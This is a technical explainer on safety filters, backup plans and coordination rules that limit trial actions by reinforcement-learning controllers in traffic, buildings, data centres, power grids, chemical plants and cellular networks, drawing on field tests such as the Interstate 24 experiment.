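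$$\min_{u,\sigma}\,(u-u^{RL})^2+\sum_j b_j\sigma_j^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i\ge -k_ih_i,\quad \dot h_j+\sigma_j\ge -k_jh_j$$

Further conditions keep the acceleration within what the car can deliver and prevent this from conflicting with the hard limit.

Slack is necessary because the follower's condition sets a lower limit on acceleration, which can conflict with the upper limit from the car ahead. In the earlier control step, suppose a driver follows 30 metres behind the learning car at a steady 25 m/s. Without slack, the learning car can brake at no more than 2 m/s². If the policy proposes braking at 4 m/s² and *b* is 1, the optimal solution is halfway between these values, so the car brakes at 3 m/s².

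At Zhou and colleagues' settings, *b* = 1 and τ = 0.3 seconds, the split is much less favourable to the follower. When only one follower's condition matters, the filter makes 8 per cent of the correction needed to satisfy it. Raising *b* to 100 would increase this to 90 per cent. The policy may learn not to propose such braking, because its reward includes the followers' speeds, but the filter alone does little to prevent it.

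The filter also needs to predict how each follower will accelerate. Zhou and colleagues estimate this from observed driving with

$$\hat F=\alpha_1 s-\alpha_2 v+\alpha_3 v_{\text{ahead}}+\text{correction}$$

where the three coefficients describe the driver's response to the gap, the driver's own speed and the speed of the car ahead, and a small neural network supplies the correction. The mean squared error was 0.0019, compared with 0.0024 for a standard linear method. However, the "human" drivers in the simulation all follow the same fixed formula, which is much easier to learn than real driving.

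Zhou and colleagues tested the trained controller in two emergencies, one of which was sudden braking by the car ahead. The filter increased the range of braking strengths and durations that the learning car could survive by almost 60 per cent. For example, when the car ahead braked at 4 m/s² for 2.5 seconds, the learning car hit it without the filter but avoided it with the filter.

In the other emergency, a driver behind accelerated by mistake. With the filter, this could last 0.8 seconds longer on average before the situation became unsafe. The filter prevented a collision with or without the learned driver model when the car directly behind accelerated, but it needed the model to prevent one when the next car back did.

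Both emergencies begin with a human driver's action, so they show that the learning car can help when someone else makes a mistake, but not how well followers are protected from its own trials. According to the abstract, the method guarantees system-level safety. According to the results section, it improves the followers' safety but does not guarantee it, and the slack variables imply the same. The method also assumes that the learning car receives the speeds and gaps of the cars behind it, but older cars do not transmit these, and a rear sensor may not detect cars beyond the first follower.

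### How a disturbance grows while every gap stays safe

Gap limits keep each pair of cars apart, but they do not make the line *string stable*, because a disturbance can still grow from car to car. A driver who reacts late must slow down more to restore a safe gap, and this extra slowing adds to the stop-and-go wave described earlier.

The linear part of Zhou and colleagues' driver model shows when this happens. If the speed of the car ahead swings up and down with frequency ω, the follower's swing is larger by the factor *G*:

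$$G(\omega)^2=\frac{\alpha_1^2+\alpha_3^2\omega^2}{(\alpha_1-\omega^2)^2+\alpha_2^2\omega^2}$$

*G* is at most 1 at every frequency only if α₂² − α₃² ≥ 2α₁, so a driver who responds strongly to the gap must also respond strongly to speed.

The simulated drivers in Zhou and colleagues' test fail this condition. At their normal speed of 15 m/s and gap of 20 metres, the coefficients are about 0.94, 1.5 and 0.9, so the left side is 1.44 and the right side is 1.88. A speed oscillation that repeats every 14 seconds grows by about 2.4 per cent from each car to the next. If the first car's speed varies by 1 m/s either way, the variation doubles after 29 cars and reaches about 11 m/s after 100, where a car's speed swings between about 4 and 26 m/s.

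If the drivers keep responding in proportion, even the gap in front of the hundredth car never falls below about 12 metres. At τ = 0.3 seconds, the required gap at 26 m/s is 8 metres, so every pair satisfies the safety condition throughout. A five-car test would hardly reveal the problem, because the swing grows by 5 per cent over two followers.

Zhou and colleagues put string stability in the reward rather than the filter, by penalising differences in speed, so the controller can trade stability against traffic flow. A learning car can also reduce a disturbance that others caused. To offset the disturbance's growth over 24 of these simulated drivers, the car would have to pass on at most 56 per cent of the swing it receives.

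### The Interstate 24 test

The CIRCLES research consortium ran the largest road test of this idea up to 2023 near Nashville, sending 100 Nissan Rogues into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The software controlled only the cars' speed. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) gives the dates as 14 to 18 November 2022.

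Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe how they trained the controller. In the simulator, a lead car replayed a real drive on the highway. Behind it came a learning car and 24 simulated human drivers with settings that made waves grow. All the exploration therefore took place where a crash could hurt nobody, and there were crashes:

| Version | Main change | Result in simulation |
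|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward covers only the learning car's fuel use and acceleration | Crashes and very large gaps |
| 2 | Penalty for gaps outside set limits | More crashes; no fuel saving for traffic as a whole |
| 3 | Fuel use of the 24 followers enters the reward | No crashes; traffic's fuel economy up 20% |
| 4 | Penalty for large gaps, and target speeds from a traffic service | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy up 23% |
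| 5 | Control through the car's own cruise control | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy up 23% |

Every step in version 1 carried a penalty, so an episode that ended early in a crash could score better than a safe drive. Counting the neighbours seems to have helped in version 3, but that version also introduced longer episodes and a record of the leading car's past speeds, so the improvement may have other causes.

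*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that chose accelerations directly and trained on 50-second pieces of recorded drives. At the 1.8 seconds per car mentioned earlier, a disturbance takes 43 seconds to pass 24 drivers, so the reward would include the effect on the last driver only for actions in the first seven seconds.

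Two simple rules could override this version's neural network. A *failsafe* braked at 3 m/s² if the time to collision fell to six seconds, using a deliberately high value for the car's own speed as a precaution. At 30 m/s behind a car of the same speed, this kept a gap of at least 30 metres. The other rule made the car accelerate if the gap exceeded 120 metres or the distance driven in six seconds, whichever was longer. The reward penalised any use of these rules so that the policy would not learn to depend on them.

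The failsafe accounted only for the car ahead. But the learning car could never brake harder than 3 m/s², which is below every limit in the table of reaction times. In those conditions, this braking cap would have protected the driver behind without any measurement of that driver.

The version used on the road instead adjusted the target speed and gap setting of the Rogue's factory-fitted cruise control, which then controlled acceleration and braking. Jang and colleagues say this let them use many more cars and rely on the manufacturer's safety features to protect the occupants. They also compared the network's outputs before and after installation, and found and fixed many bugs in test drives.

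To avoid slowing traffic too much, the researchers used the controller designed for congestion only below 60 miles per hour and switched to another controller above that. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the congestion controller had reduced average speed by 28 to 34 per cent, depending on the source of its target speeds.

The deployed controller received its own speed and settings, a signal showing whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, and target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old. None of these inputs described the cars behind, so the controller could not have responded if it had caused one of their drivers to brake hard.

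Roadside cameras could observe those drivers. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes almost 300 of them along this stretch, recording more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Software converts the video into each vehicle's path, so researchers can find short gaps and sudden braking near the test cars. They have to estimate fuel use from speed and acceleration, and the cameras cannot show what the same drivers would have done without the test cars. *CIRCLES*, the US Department of Energy's record of the project, puts the test cars' local share of traffic at more than 2 per cent, so any effect has to be distinguished from the usual variation between mornings.

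Jang and colleagues say that their policies could dampen large traffic waves in the field test, which is evidence of a benefit to traffic as a whole. They chose the controller by its simulated fuel economy, traffic flow and speed, none of which measures near-collisions behind a test car. The cars also ran an exported copy of a network trained in simulation, so the test is better evidence about learned controllers than about exploration on the road.

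The cameras have since recorded traffic for another learned system on the same highway, which sets variable speed limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses the recorded vehicle paths to assess how well the system's signs warn approaching drivers. A test of learning cars could use such paths to look for harm to the drivers behind them.

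### Overcaution and displaced risk

Safety filters are often criticised for making vehicles too cautious. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, write that methods from control theory often enforce safety but make behaviour inefficient, and that vehicles among many obstacles can become deadlocked. Their method, for several learning agents, keeps actions within the safe range by a direct calculation instead of an optimisation at every step. They report nearly perfect safety rates in simulation. But the safety margin between two agents depends on both being able to brake to avoid each other, and a distracted human driver may not brake in time.

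In traffic simulations, caution does not always reduce performance, although the larger gaps that save fuel can take up road space. With 4 per cent of cars under learned control and other drivers free to change lanes, Lichtlé and colleagues found a 15 per cent improvement in fuel economy on the drive with the worst waves, and 5 per cent less traffic flow. But in Jang and colleagues' simulated wave, the controller used on Interstate 24 increased flow by about 2 per cent and reduced speed by a similar amount. Zhou and colleagues' controller learned faster with a filter, because the filter left fewer actions to try.

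Making a filter less cautious can also shift risk to the car behind. Suppose the learning car, travelling at a steady 25 m/s, approaches a car doing 15 m/s, with τ = 1 second. With *k* = 0.5, the filter starts to brake when the gap is 45 metres, and the braking peaks at 2.5 m/s². With *k* = 2, it starts at 30 metres, and the braking peaks at 5 m/s². Both settings protect the learning car, but the later, harder braking gives the driver behind less time to react. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related weakness in filters that intervene only at the edge of the safe range, using a parameter that sets how strongly the filter intervenes before that point. A car's designer should consider the vehicle behind when choosing such a parameter.

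Large gaps create a different risk, because other drivers move into them. Suppose a learning car at 30 m/s has opened a 60-metre gap, and a five-metre car travelling at the same speed moves into the middle. The remaining gap is 27.5 metres, which is below the 30-metre threshold in the Interstate 24 failsafe, so the learning car brakes at 3 m/s² and the driver behind has to respond. Responding more gently when the gap is not shrinking would avoid this, but the gap would stay shorter for a few seconds.

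A filter can also change where the whole system settles. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses cases in which a controller would reach its target without a filter, but with one may stop somewhere else or repeat the same cycle indefinitely. In traffic, such a cycle could mean repeated braking and accelerating, a kind of disturbance that grows down a line of cars.

Including the followers in the filter reduces the risk transferred to them but does not eliminate it. In Zhou and colleagues' design, the learning car makes room for a driver behind by using up its own margin in front. When that margin runs out, the hard limit protects the learning car, and the follower bears the remaining risk. This priority makes sense if hitting the car ahead would also endanger the follower. It is harder to justify when the learning car caused the conflict by trying an action, since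 it could have kept its speed. For trial actions, the filter could instead treat the follower's condition as a hard limit too, and cancel the trial if the two conditions conflict. It could then relax the follower's condition only in emergencies that others cause.

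## Limiting trial actions in plants, buildings and power grids

The temperature of a server aisle after a fan slows down can't be calculated with a formula as simple as the one for the gap between two cars. But plants and buildings, unlike traffic, usually have a long record of measurements from sensors that the operator owns. Filters for this equipment can therefore learn from data how each monitored quantity responds to an action.

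### The linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, describe a filter of this kind for systems such as data-centre cooling. Each monitored quantity *c*ᵢ, such as a temperature, has an upper limit *C*ᵢ. A small neural network estimates how the quantity responds to the action:

$$c_i(s')\approx c_i(s)+g_i(s)^{\top}a$$

Here *c*ᵢ(*s*) is the present value, *c*ᵢ(*s′*) is the value one step later, and *a* is the action, which has one number per actuator. The network's output *g*ᵢ(*s*) is the expected change in the value per unit of each actuator's number. This output can vary with the state, but within any one state the expected change is linear in the action.

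Like the vehicle filter, the *safety layer* then chooses the permitted action nearest to the policy's proposal *a*ᴿᴸ. Dalal and colleagues assume that such an action exists and that at most one limit *binds*, meaning that it holds the corrected action back. The answer then needs no search:

$$\lambda_i=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{c_i(s)+g_i^{\top}a^{RL}-C_i}{g_i^{\top}g_i}\Big),\qquad a=a^{RL}-\lambda_m\,g_m$$

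The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed limit *i*, and *m* is the quantity with the largest λ. If the proposed action would exceed no limit, every λ is zero and the action stays unchanged. The calculation takes three lines of code.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a controller moved a ball inside a box or steered a spaceship between walls. With the layer, there were no violations in any of the ten runs on each task. When they replaced the layer with a penalty for positions near the walls, there were many violations at every setting they tried. The layer also made learning faster.

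These tasks suit the method because usually only the nearest wall matters, so only one limit binds. The violation counts come from evaluation episodes run after each training episode, so they exclude violations during training. The network first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which ended early whenever the ball or spaceship crossed a limit. On a real plant, collecting such data would itself need a safety check.

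### Two zones and one damper

The two assumptions can fail even in a small building. Suppose a damper divides cool air between zones A and B, and opening it further sends more of the air to B. The next temperatures, in degrees Celsius, are

$$T_A=26.0+0.5a,\qquad T_B=27.9-0.4a$$

and both zones have a limit of 27 °C. The policy proposes a trial action of 3:

1. The model predicts 27.5 °C in zone A, which is 0.5 too high, and 26.7 °C in zone B.
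2. For A, λ is 0.5/0.5² = 2. For B it is zero, because the proposal respects B's limit.
3. The layer reduces the action to 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, which brings A to exactly 27 °C.
4. At this setting, B reaches 27.1 °C.

The original proposal would have kept zone B within its limit, but the correction pushed it over. Running the layer a second time would raise the action to 2.25 to protect B, which would take A to 27.125 °C, and a third run would return the action to 2. No damper setting protects both zones, because A needs an action of at most 2 and B needs an action of at least 2.25.

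Dalal and colleagues suggest merging limits when more than one may bind at once, for instance by modelling only the distance to the nearer of two walls. In this building, the merged quantity would be the higher of the two temperatures. As the action increases, this temperature falls until the action reaches about 2.11 and then rises, so a straight line cannot represent it.

A general solver that handles several binding limits would at least report that no permitted action exists, and the system could then switch to a fallback. The fallback needs another actuator, because the baseline controller has no safe damper setting either. Suppose it can also cool the supply air, which lowers both temperatures by 0.3 degrees per unit. The same formula then sets the damper to 2.26 and the extra cooling to 0.44, and the zones reach 27.0 and 26.9 °C. If there is no other actuator, the operator has to choose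 which limit to exceed. Splitting the excess would leave each zone 0.06 degrees too warm, which is harmless in an office but might not be in a reactor.

Dalal and colleagues' model starts from the present temperature, so it predicts no change when the action is zero, but a zone in full sun warms up anyway. The example also departs from their model by including this warming in the constants 26.0 and 27.9. If the constants left it out, the layer would react too late.

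### Keeping a backup plan

The safety layer looks only one step ahead, so it can accept an action that leads to a state where every later action breaks a limit. A *predictive safety filter* accepts an action only if a safe plan for the following steps exists. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) introduced such a filter for a single central controller. Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, divide the work among connected units, such as the zones of a building. Each step goes as follows:

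1. Each unit's learning controller proposes an action.
2. The units search together for backup plans that respect every limit and start as close as possible to the proposals. Each plan must end in a set of states where a simple, known controller can respect the limits indefinitely.
3. Each unit carries out the first action of its plan.
4. At the next step, the units search again. The remainder of the old plan, extended by one action from the simple controller, is still valid, so at least one safe option always exists.

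The guarantee in step 4 depends on the model of each unit:

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_{j\in N_i}A_{ij}\,x_j(t)+B_i\,u_i(t)+G_i\,w_i(t)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the unit's state, *u*ᵢ its action and *N*ᵢ the unit together with its neighbours. The sum explicitly includes the neighbours' influence. The *disturbance* *w*ᵢ covers model errors and outside events, and the designer must state how large it can be.

A unit that cannot learn its neighbours' plans could instead treat their whole influence as part of *w*ᵢ. This needs less communication but makes the filter more cautious. For example, suppose a zone has a limit of 27 °C, and feedback halves any deviation from the plan at each step. If a disturbance can add up to *w* degrees per step, the deviation can grow to *w* + *w*/2 + *w*/4 + …, or 2*w*. The plan must therefore stay 2*w* below the limit:

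| What the allowance has to cover | Allowance *w* per step | Highest planned temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Model error, with the neighbours' plans known | 0.05 °C | 26.9 °C |
| Also the neighbours' routine changes | 0.2 °C | 26.6 °C |
| Also the neighbours' trial actions | 0.5 °C | 26.0 °C |

If the zone cannot be cooled below 26.5 °C on a hot day, the last allowance leaves no valid plan. A smaller allowance would leave room for trials, but the guarantee would no longer hold if a neighbour caused a larger change than the allowance covers.

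Muntwiler and colleagues reduce this caution by letting units share a fixed allowance for deviations from the plans. A unit whose controller proposes something unusual can use allowance that its neighbours do not need. How much can be transferred depends on the shape of the network. In one star-shaped example, the outer units can transfer allowance freely among themselves, but in a ring-shaped one, the transfer rule prevents any exchange.

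In a simulation of nine masses joined by springs and dampers, one mass had very little room to move in one direction. Its controller would have pushed it past the limit, but the filter slowed it in time. For a mass far from its limits, the filter left the controller's actions unchanged. The controllers followed fixed rules and did not explore, so the test shows that the filter can correct an unsafe controller but not how it would affect learning. The method also requires a linear model, complete measurements and two-way communication between neighbouring units.

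### Voltage limits that depend on many devices

On a power grid, an action that is safe on its own can break a limit because of what other devices are doing. The earlier formula for one battery on a feeder extends to several devices by adding up their effects:

$$V_i\approx V_0+\frac{1}{V_0}\sum_j\big(R_{ij}P_j+X_{ij}Q_j\big)$$

*V*₀ is the voltage at the substation, and *P*ⱼ and *Q*ⱼ are the active and reactive power that device *j* supplies. *R*ᵢⱼ is the resistance of the line that *i* and *j* share on the way to the substation, and *X*ᵢⱼ is the corresponding reactance, which determines the effect of reactive power.

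Suppose batteries A, B and C connect to a 400-volt feeder at resistances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 ohms from the substation, and the limit is 420 volts. B and C each supply 20 kW. A learning controller then tries supplying 20 kW from A:

| Connection point | Before the trial | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 410 V | 415 V |
| Battery B | 415 V | 420 V |
| Battery C | 417.5 V | 422.5 V |

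A filter that uses only A's own meter would allow this trial, although it breaks the limit at C. A fixed range for A's power would not solve the problem either, because the safe range depends on B and C. A may supply no more than 10 kW when both are active, but this trial would be harmless if both were idle, since C would reach only 405 volts. A range that is safe in every situation would block most useful trials, so the filter needs current voltages from the rest of the feeder.

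It can also make smaller corrections if it controls all three batteries. To meet the limit at C, the linear safety layer would reduce output by 1.4 kW at A, 2.1 kW at B and 2.8 kW at C. The total reduction is 6.2 kW, compared with 10 kW if only A changes. However, B and C then lose output because of a trial at A. If B and C are also learning, the three controllers have to share the margin as well.

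A can also correct C's voltage by absorbing reactive power, which is measured in kilovars. If the shared reactance between A and C is 0.05 ohms, absorbing 20 kilovars brings C back to 420 volts while A keeps supplying 20 kW. This requires power electronics rated for about 28 kilovolt-amperes rather than 20. Engineers call this *volt-VAR control*, and *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (2021) cites a study that applies safe reinforcement learning to it. The 2021 paper itself is about a cooling network that offers reserve capacity to the power grid, where an action can affect both the grid and the cooled buildings.

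The same conflict can arise with a substation transformer as with the damper. If the permitted range is 360 to 420 volts, and solar panels raise one feeder to 422 while heavy demand pulls another down to 361, the first must drop by at least 2 volts but the second can drop by only 1. A transformer that changes both feeders equally cannot bring both within range. The fallback has to act on one feeder alone, for example through its batteries.

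Muntwiler and colleagues point out that violating voltage or current limits can shorten a grid's life, and that the law often restricts such violations. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) draws on research into safe learning for data-centre cooling and for *reconfiguration*, in which switches change the route that power takes. Reconfiguration would alter the shared resistances in the formula, so a filter that learned them before a switch opened could protect the wrong customers afterwards.

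### Three hours of trials in a data centre

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested a simpler form of protection on a live server floor at Google. Dozens of air handlers cool the floor by blowing air past pipes of cold water. The learning controller set each one's fan speed and water valve. During exploration, it changed every setting *u* at random every 30 seconds:

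$$u(t+1)=\max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u(t)+v)\big)$$

The random step *v* was between −Δ and Δ. Lazic and colleagues took the range from *u*ₘᵢₙ to *u*ₘₐₓ from historical data. Where no such data exist, they recommend starting with a narrow range and gradually widening it. They limited the size of each step because large changes can wear out the equipment. For example, a fan limited to between 50 and 80 per cent, with a largest step of 5 percentage points, would need at least three minutes to cross its range.

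These limits apply to each setting separately, not to the temperatures that result. A fan speed that was safe while nearby fans ran fast may not be safe when all of them run slowly, and Lazic and colleagues note that the old controllers had covered only a narrow range of combinations. Independent random changes make the worst combinations rare, but the exploration rule doesn't prevent them. If each of six fans spends a fifth of its time in the lowest fifth of its range, all six will be there together about 0.006 per cent of the time.

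Lazic and colleagues then fitted a linear model of how the air handlers interact. It predicts each quantity from the last five time steps and from nearby equipment only:

- the temperature of the air leaving an air handler depends only on that air handler
- the temperature in a cold aisle depends on up to six air handlers in three aisles
- the air pressure depends on up to ten air handlers in five aisles.

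In effect, each quantity is checked within its own radius. Because the floor has a regular layout, one set of coefficients can describe many locations, which reduces the data needed. Three hours of exploration were enough to train the model. Control based on a model trained on a week of routine data, 56 times as much, cost about 7 per cent more, because the old controllers had rarely varied their settings in informative ways.

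After exploration, the controller chose all the settings together. It kept the limits on each setting's range and step size but applied only penalties to deviations in temperature and pressure.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits this work with a rigorously documented cost reduction of 17.9 per cent. That figure matches the measure that the controller minimised, which includes the squares of the fan and valve settings. The financial saving was 6 per cent with the old type of temperature target and about 9 per cent when the system controlled the aisle temperature directly. Both savings come from comparing about a day of operation with each new controller to a week with the old ones. The old controllers cost less to run when server load was low and the incoming water was cool.

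### Live trials in commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports longer trials at two sites, run with Trane, a supplier of building controls. One site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other served shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These buildings count as neighbours because their occupants depend on the chilled water but have no control over the trials.

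Every five minutes, the controller considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measured quantities such as water temperature. Checking an action against its own limits is simple, but the other 24 limits required a prediction of the next 15 minutes. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the controller kept only actions with

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

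where μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation, *u* the limit and α = 1. For a water temperature limit of 7.2 °C, an action with a predicted maximum of 7.0 °C passes if the standard deviation is 0.1 degrees but not if it is 0.3.

The safety margin blocks actions whose effect on a limit is uncertain. The controller chose at random among the remaining actions 5 per cent of the time, favouring those whose energy use was uncertain and might be low. It took about 14 of these exploratory actions on each day it ran. The margin is modest. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an action that only just passes has a 16 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. Luo and colleagues accepted small violations of these 24 limits, but not of the limits on actions.

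The old controller and the learning controller ran on alternate days for three months. After adjusting for weather and demand, Luo and colleagues found energy savings of 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent at the mixed-use site. The learning controller stayed within the measured limits most of the time, about as often as the old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but stresses that they are two field experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment.

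Some actions have effects that last longer than 15 minutes. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off too early could leave a building short of cooling until the chiller could restart. Luo and colleagues therefore set the number of chillers with hand-written rules instead of the learned model. They left the order in which chillers start to the existing system, because changing that order has effects that last for weeks. Excluding these actions reduces the possible savings, but it is safer than letting a controller try actions whose results it cannot predict.

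During some control cycles, every candidate action broke at least one limit, as in the damper example. Luo and colleagues traced this to conflicting limits and worked with Trane to relax some of them. They also found limits that forbade actions the old controller had already taken. An operator can notice an overly strict limit because it blocks actions, but may discover a missing limit only after a neighbouring component has been harmed.

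The old controller remained the default throughout. A human operator had to flip a switch before the learning controller could take over, and the system returned to the old controller automatically if no permitted action remained or a violation exceeded the tolerance. Either company could also stop the trial, and an operator then had to flip the switch again to restart it. The building's own control system separately checked each action and could change it.

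### Why a filter needs trial data

Luo and colleagues' early prediction models had low errors, but their predictions didn't depend on the controller's actions. The old controller had almost always chosen the same settings, so a model could predict well from weather and demand alone. Such a model would predict the same temperature for every candidate action, so a filter based on it would either pass them all or block them all.

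To check the model, Luo and colleagues changed one action at a time in it and compared the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then selected the model's inputs by hand and trained it only on data from the learning controller, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. Dalal and colleagues had seen something similar in simulation. Holding one random action for a whole episode, instead of choosing a new one at every step, made their model more accurate but their safety layer less effective.

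An operator therefore has to try varied actions to build a learned filter, before that filter can check them. The operator can start by keeping actions within fixed ranges and changing them in small steps, as in the data centre, then widen the ranges once the model correctly predicts the effects of individual actions.

Even with a good model, sensor errors can hide a violation. At one site, the chillers' own thermometers read about one degree Celsius higher than the thermometer on the shared supply pipe, and the limit applied to the shared reading. The learning controller used this difference to save energy by raising the chillers' temperature targets. This is harmless if the shared thermometer is correct, but if it reads too low, the buildings receive warmer water than the limit allows and the data show no violation.

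### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Chemical plants leave less room for live trials. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that these plants typically need limits that hold at every time step, during training and afterwards.

The Japanese control company Yokogawa moved most of the learning away from the plant. Its algorithm controls two valves on a column that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi. Operators had set these valves by hand because conventional automation could not control them well. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes three stages. The algorithm first explored in a simulator. Operators then reviewed its proposals and entered the valve settings themselves. In the last stage, the algorithm controlled the valves directly.

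Yokogawa (2022) announced a first live test of 35 days. The companies formally adopted the system after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it ran without problems, kept product quality stable and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The controller aims to keep the liquid level within 5 per cent of its target. Separate safety equipment protects the plant, and operators can switch from the learned controller back to the normal system at any time.

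During the 35 days, the system moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of, and they telephoned a plant employee several times to ask whether they should stop it. Unfamiliar actions make human supervision harder because they may be either improvements or the start of a fault. The operators would have learned more from a prediction of the level and product quality over the next hour than they did from the valve positions.

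The companies' accounts differ about the control model's use after maintenance, which matters for safety. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. The later account says a new version of the model started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. If both refer to the same shutdown, the year of operation is weaker evidence that the original model could cope with a changed plant.

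The published results cover the column's own level, product quality and steam use. The column saves steam by using as much waste heat as possible, which could leave less for other equipment on the same source. The trial shows that a learned controller can run a real column for a year, but it provides little evidence about whether exploring on a real column is safe, because the exploration took place in a simulator.

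### Simulation and hardware in 2025 and 2026

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) tries to narrow what a learning controller can do in a chemical plant by having it adjust the recipes that plants already use. These recipes often consist of steady ramps and constant settings that last until some condition holds. The algorithm might change a reactor's heating rate from 1.0 to 1.1 degrees per minute, for example, but could not move the steam valve up and down at random. Engineers can read such a recipe before using it and can warn the operators of equipment on the same steam supply. They still have to check combined effects, because three reactors that each heat slightly faster may together need more steam than the boiler can provide.

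*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) studies a safety gate for a supervisory controller on a standard test problem, not a working column. In a distillation column, a change that improves the top product can worsen the bottom one, so two limits can conflict, as in the two zones. A benchmark lets researchers create such conflicts repeatedly without spoiling any product. However, it includes only the couplings its designers built in, so researchers cannot use it to discover unexpected effects on neighbouring units.

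*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a working data centre. Their system used *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data without taking trial actions and so avoids harm to neighbouring equipment during training. But if the new policy chooses a setting that earlier controllers never used, that action is untested and needs the same limits and fallback as a deliberate trial.

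## When several controllers explore at once

An impact check that evaluates each trial separately can approve trials that together exceed the limit. Suppose six cells, each with its own learning controller, surround a seventh. A trial in any of the six slows the seventh by 2 per cent, and the limit is 5 per cent. Each trial passes on its own, but if all six run at once and their effects add, the seventh cell slows by 12 per cent.

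Even if controllers explore rarely, their trials will sometimes coincide. If each of the six controllers decides once a minute and explores in 5 per cent of its decisions, the mean loss in the seventh cell is only 0.6 per cent. But three or more will explore in the same minute about three times a day, and three simultaneous trials cause a 6 per cent loss.

### When effects do not add

The 12 per cent figure is slightly too high if the harm is interference. Suppose a phone in the seventh cell receives a signal ten times as strong as interference plus noise. If each trial alone adds enough interference to cut the phone's highest possible data rate by 2 per cent, six at once cut it by 10.5 per cent.

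Waiting times behave in the opposite way. Suppose users demand 80 per cent of the seventh cell's normal capacity, and each trial removes 2 per cent of that capacity. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is proportional to 1/(capacity − demand). One trial then lengthens the wait by 11 per cent, two at once by 25 per cent, and six at once by 150 per cent. Adding up six separate effects would predict only 67 per cent.

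Effects can also partly cancel each other. If one cell's trial speeds up the seventh cell by 3 per cent while another cell's trial slows it by 7 per cent, the measured loss is 4 per cent and both trials appear acceptable. When the first trial ends, the loss rises to 7 per cent.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the part of the harm that separate checks miss as

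$$\Delta_{\text{joint}}-\sum_i\Delta_i$$

where Δ_joint is the change in expected harm when several agents change their actions together, and Δᵢ is the change when only agent *i* does. For the waiting times, this difference is 83 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues study attackers who falsify what some agents observe, not trials. Their upper limit on the extra harm grows in proportion to the size of the falsification but with the square of the number of agents attacked, so it is nine times as high for six agents as for two. If trials behave similarly, limiting how many cells explore at once matters more than shrinking each trial.

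Zhu and colleagues also show that agents not under attack can often offset a small increase in harm by adjusting their own actions. Cells that are not exploring might similarly offset harm from a neighbour's trial, but if all six are exploring, none is free to compensate.

### Taking turns

Letting two of the six cells explore at a time costs the seventh 4 per cent, which is within its limit. A coordinator can arrange this with two permits:

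1. A cell that wants to explore asks for a permit.
2. If one is free, the coordinator grants it until a stated time.
3. The cell runs its trial, restores the old setting and waits for the effects to fade, all before that time.
4. The permit passes to the next cell.

In a real network, each of the six cells has other neighbours, so it needs a permit for every cell that its trial can affect. If the layout is a regular hexagonal grid, the operator can use a fixed timetable instead. The operator sorts the cells into seven groups so that any cell and its six neighbours all belong to different groups. If two groups explore at a time, no cell has more than two exploring neighbours.

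If the notice that a trial is still running arrives late, the coordinator may issue two new permits while two old trials continue, and the seventh cell then loses 8 per cent. Expiry times prevent this if the cells' clocks agree. A late permit is less dangerous because it only delays a trial. A neighbour that explores without a permit raises the loss to 6 per cent. Issuing only one permit at a time would keep the loss within the limit even with one such neighbour, but the six cells would then need six rounds instead of three.

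### Dividing the limit

The operator can instead give each cell a fixed share of the limit. An equal split allows each cell 0.83 per cent, which is too little for any trial, even though any two trials would be safe together. Equal shares can work for settings that allow small changes, such as transmit power, but not for an antenna that moves only in whole degrees. The operator could also give two cells 2.5 per cent each and the others nothing, which allows two trials at once, and rotate these shares so that the cells take turns.

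Fixed shares need no messages during trials, so they suit neighbours with slow or unreliable links. Transferring a share does need messages. The giver should reduce its own share before the receiver uses the extra, so that a late message leaves part of the limit unused instead of letting two cells use the same part at once. A neighbour that exceeds its share can still break the limit, and one that keeps a share it does not need prevents the others from using it.

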